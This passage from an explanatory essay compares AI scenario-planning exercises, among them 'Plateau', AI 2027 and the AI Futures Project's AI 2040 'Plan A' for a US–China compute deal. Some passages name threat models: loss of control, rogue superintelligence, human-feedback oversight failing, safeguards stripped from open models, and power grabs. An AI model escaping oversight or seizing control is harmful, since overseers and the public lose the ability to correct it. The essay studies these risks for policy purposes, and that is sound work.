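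The two endings of "Plateau" depend on whether a company's enormous, risky training run succeeds. If it fails, investors lose interest and society has time to adapt. If it succeeds, rivals copy the method, outsiders remove the safeguards from a freely available model, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Nobody controls the training result, so "Plateau" is more useful than *AI 2027* for testing whether a policy works either way. *AI 2027* splits on a committee's vote, which directs attention to who makes the decision.

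In the second ending, people with powerful tools cause a disaster, but the Centre for Future Generations also names loss of control among its main findings. It warns that oversight by human feedback may fail as models improve, and that commercial and geopolitical rivalry encourages superficial fixes. In one ending of another scenario, "Big AI", a few firms control AI so completely that governments can't challenge them, which is closer to the concern about coups.

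| Exercise | Variables | How the organisers chose scenarios | Where takeover or loss of control appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Capability, controllability, number of leading developers | Picked five neglected and mostly extreme cases | "Rogue ASI", and a takeover by people in "Hyperpower" |
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties, including capability, security and cooperation | Revised a set that experts had voted for in 2023 | A threat in "Take-Off", and smaller rogue systems in "Open Frontier" |
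| Centre for Future Generations | Speed of progress and concentration of development, among other factors | Wrote five scenarios with two endings each | Loss of control is among the main findings |

These three exercises aren't independent evidence for the same view. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite the European scenarios. All three organisations were also looking for futures that would challenge policymakers, so they would probably have included some loss of control even if most of their experts thought it unlikely.

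### *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends

*AI 2027* most clearly influenced its own authors' next project, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what they think should happen, whereas *AI 2027* described what they thought might. They published it in July 2026, after spending most of a year on it. It details the international deal that Larsen had helped to promote.

According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the two likely results of the present race are extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Even if a company aligned its systems, a tiny group might control the world's only army of superintelligences for several months. "Plan A", as the authors call their proposal, is meant to avoid both outcomes:

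1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race recklessly to superintelligence.
2. All AI research becomes public, so that governments can see what developers are doing and enforce limits.
3. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.
4. The countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The name suggests that each side could destroy the other's AI computers if the deal broke down.
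5. Companies in several countries improve their systems slowly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Public research would remove the secrecy that Kokotajlo's earlier scenarios depend on, which should make it harder for one project to build a hidden lead or conceal a dangerous model. It would also give more people access to dangerous methods, so the plan depends on governments enforcing limits on what companies may build.

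The AI Futures Project chose a scenario because it believes most AI policies look worse when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. It calls this "scenario scrutiny" and notes that climate bodies and pandemic planners do similar work. It also compares Plan A with four alternatives, labeled B, C, D and S.

*AI 2040* recommends that governments adopt its plan, and the events that follow are predictions of what would happen if they did. Most of these predictions can't be tested unless governments adopt the plan, so *AI 2040* will be harder to check than *AI 2027*. Some are also very bold. According to a footnote quoted by one reader, the world economy would grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, even with strict limits on AI and robots.

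### Would the two governments agree?

One objection is that the United States and China would never accept such a deal. A reader of the launch post argued that the scenario assumes political leaders will think much like AI safety researchers by 2028. He wrote that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and that the idea of superintelligence sounds absurd to an ordinary presidential candidate.

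He also thought the scenario left out a more likely response. If voters dislike AI companies and Congress thinks they are too powerful, the American government might take the companies over. He doubted that a deal with China was compatible with private ownership, because a government would want a deal only if it believed in superintelligence, and a government that believed in it wouldn't leave it to private firms.

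The second half of this dilemma is stronger than the first. Governments already let private companies build weapons under strict supervision, so they might do the same with AI. But inspections and public research address the danger that a country will sign the deal and cheat, and don't make its leaders any more willing to sign.

Kokotajlo and colleagues reply in advance that Plan A only needs to be plausible enough to aim for. A small chance of success can justify some effort. Suppose a deal would cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 10%, and campaigning raised the chance of a deal from 5% to 10%. The campaign would reduce the overall risk by 1.5 percentage points, which is a lot for one campaign. But the same effort might reduce the risk more if it went towards a weaker measure that governments were much more likely to accept, such as inspections of the largest training runs.
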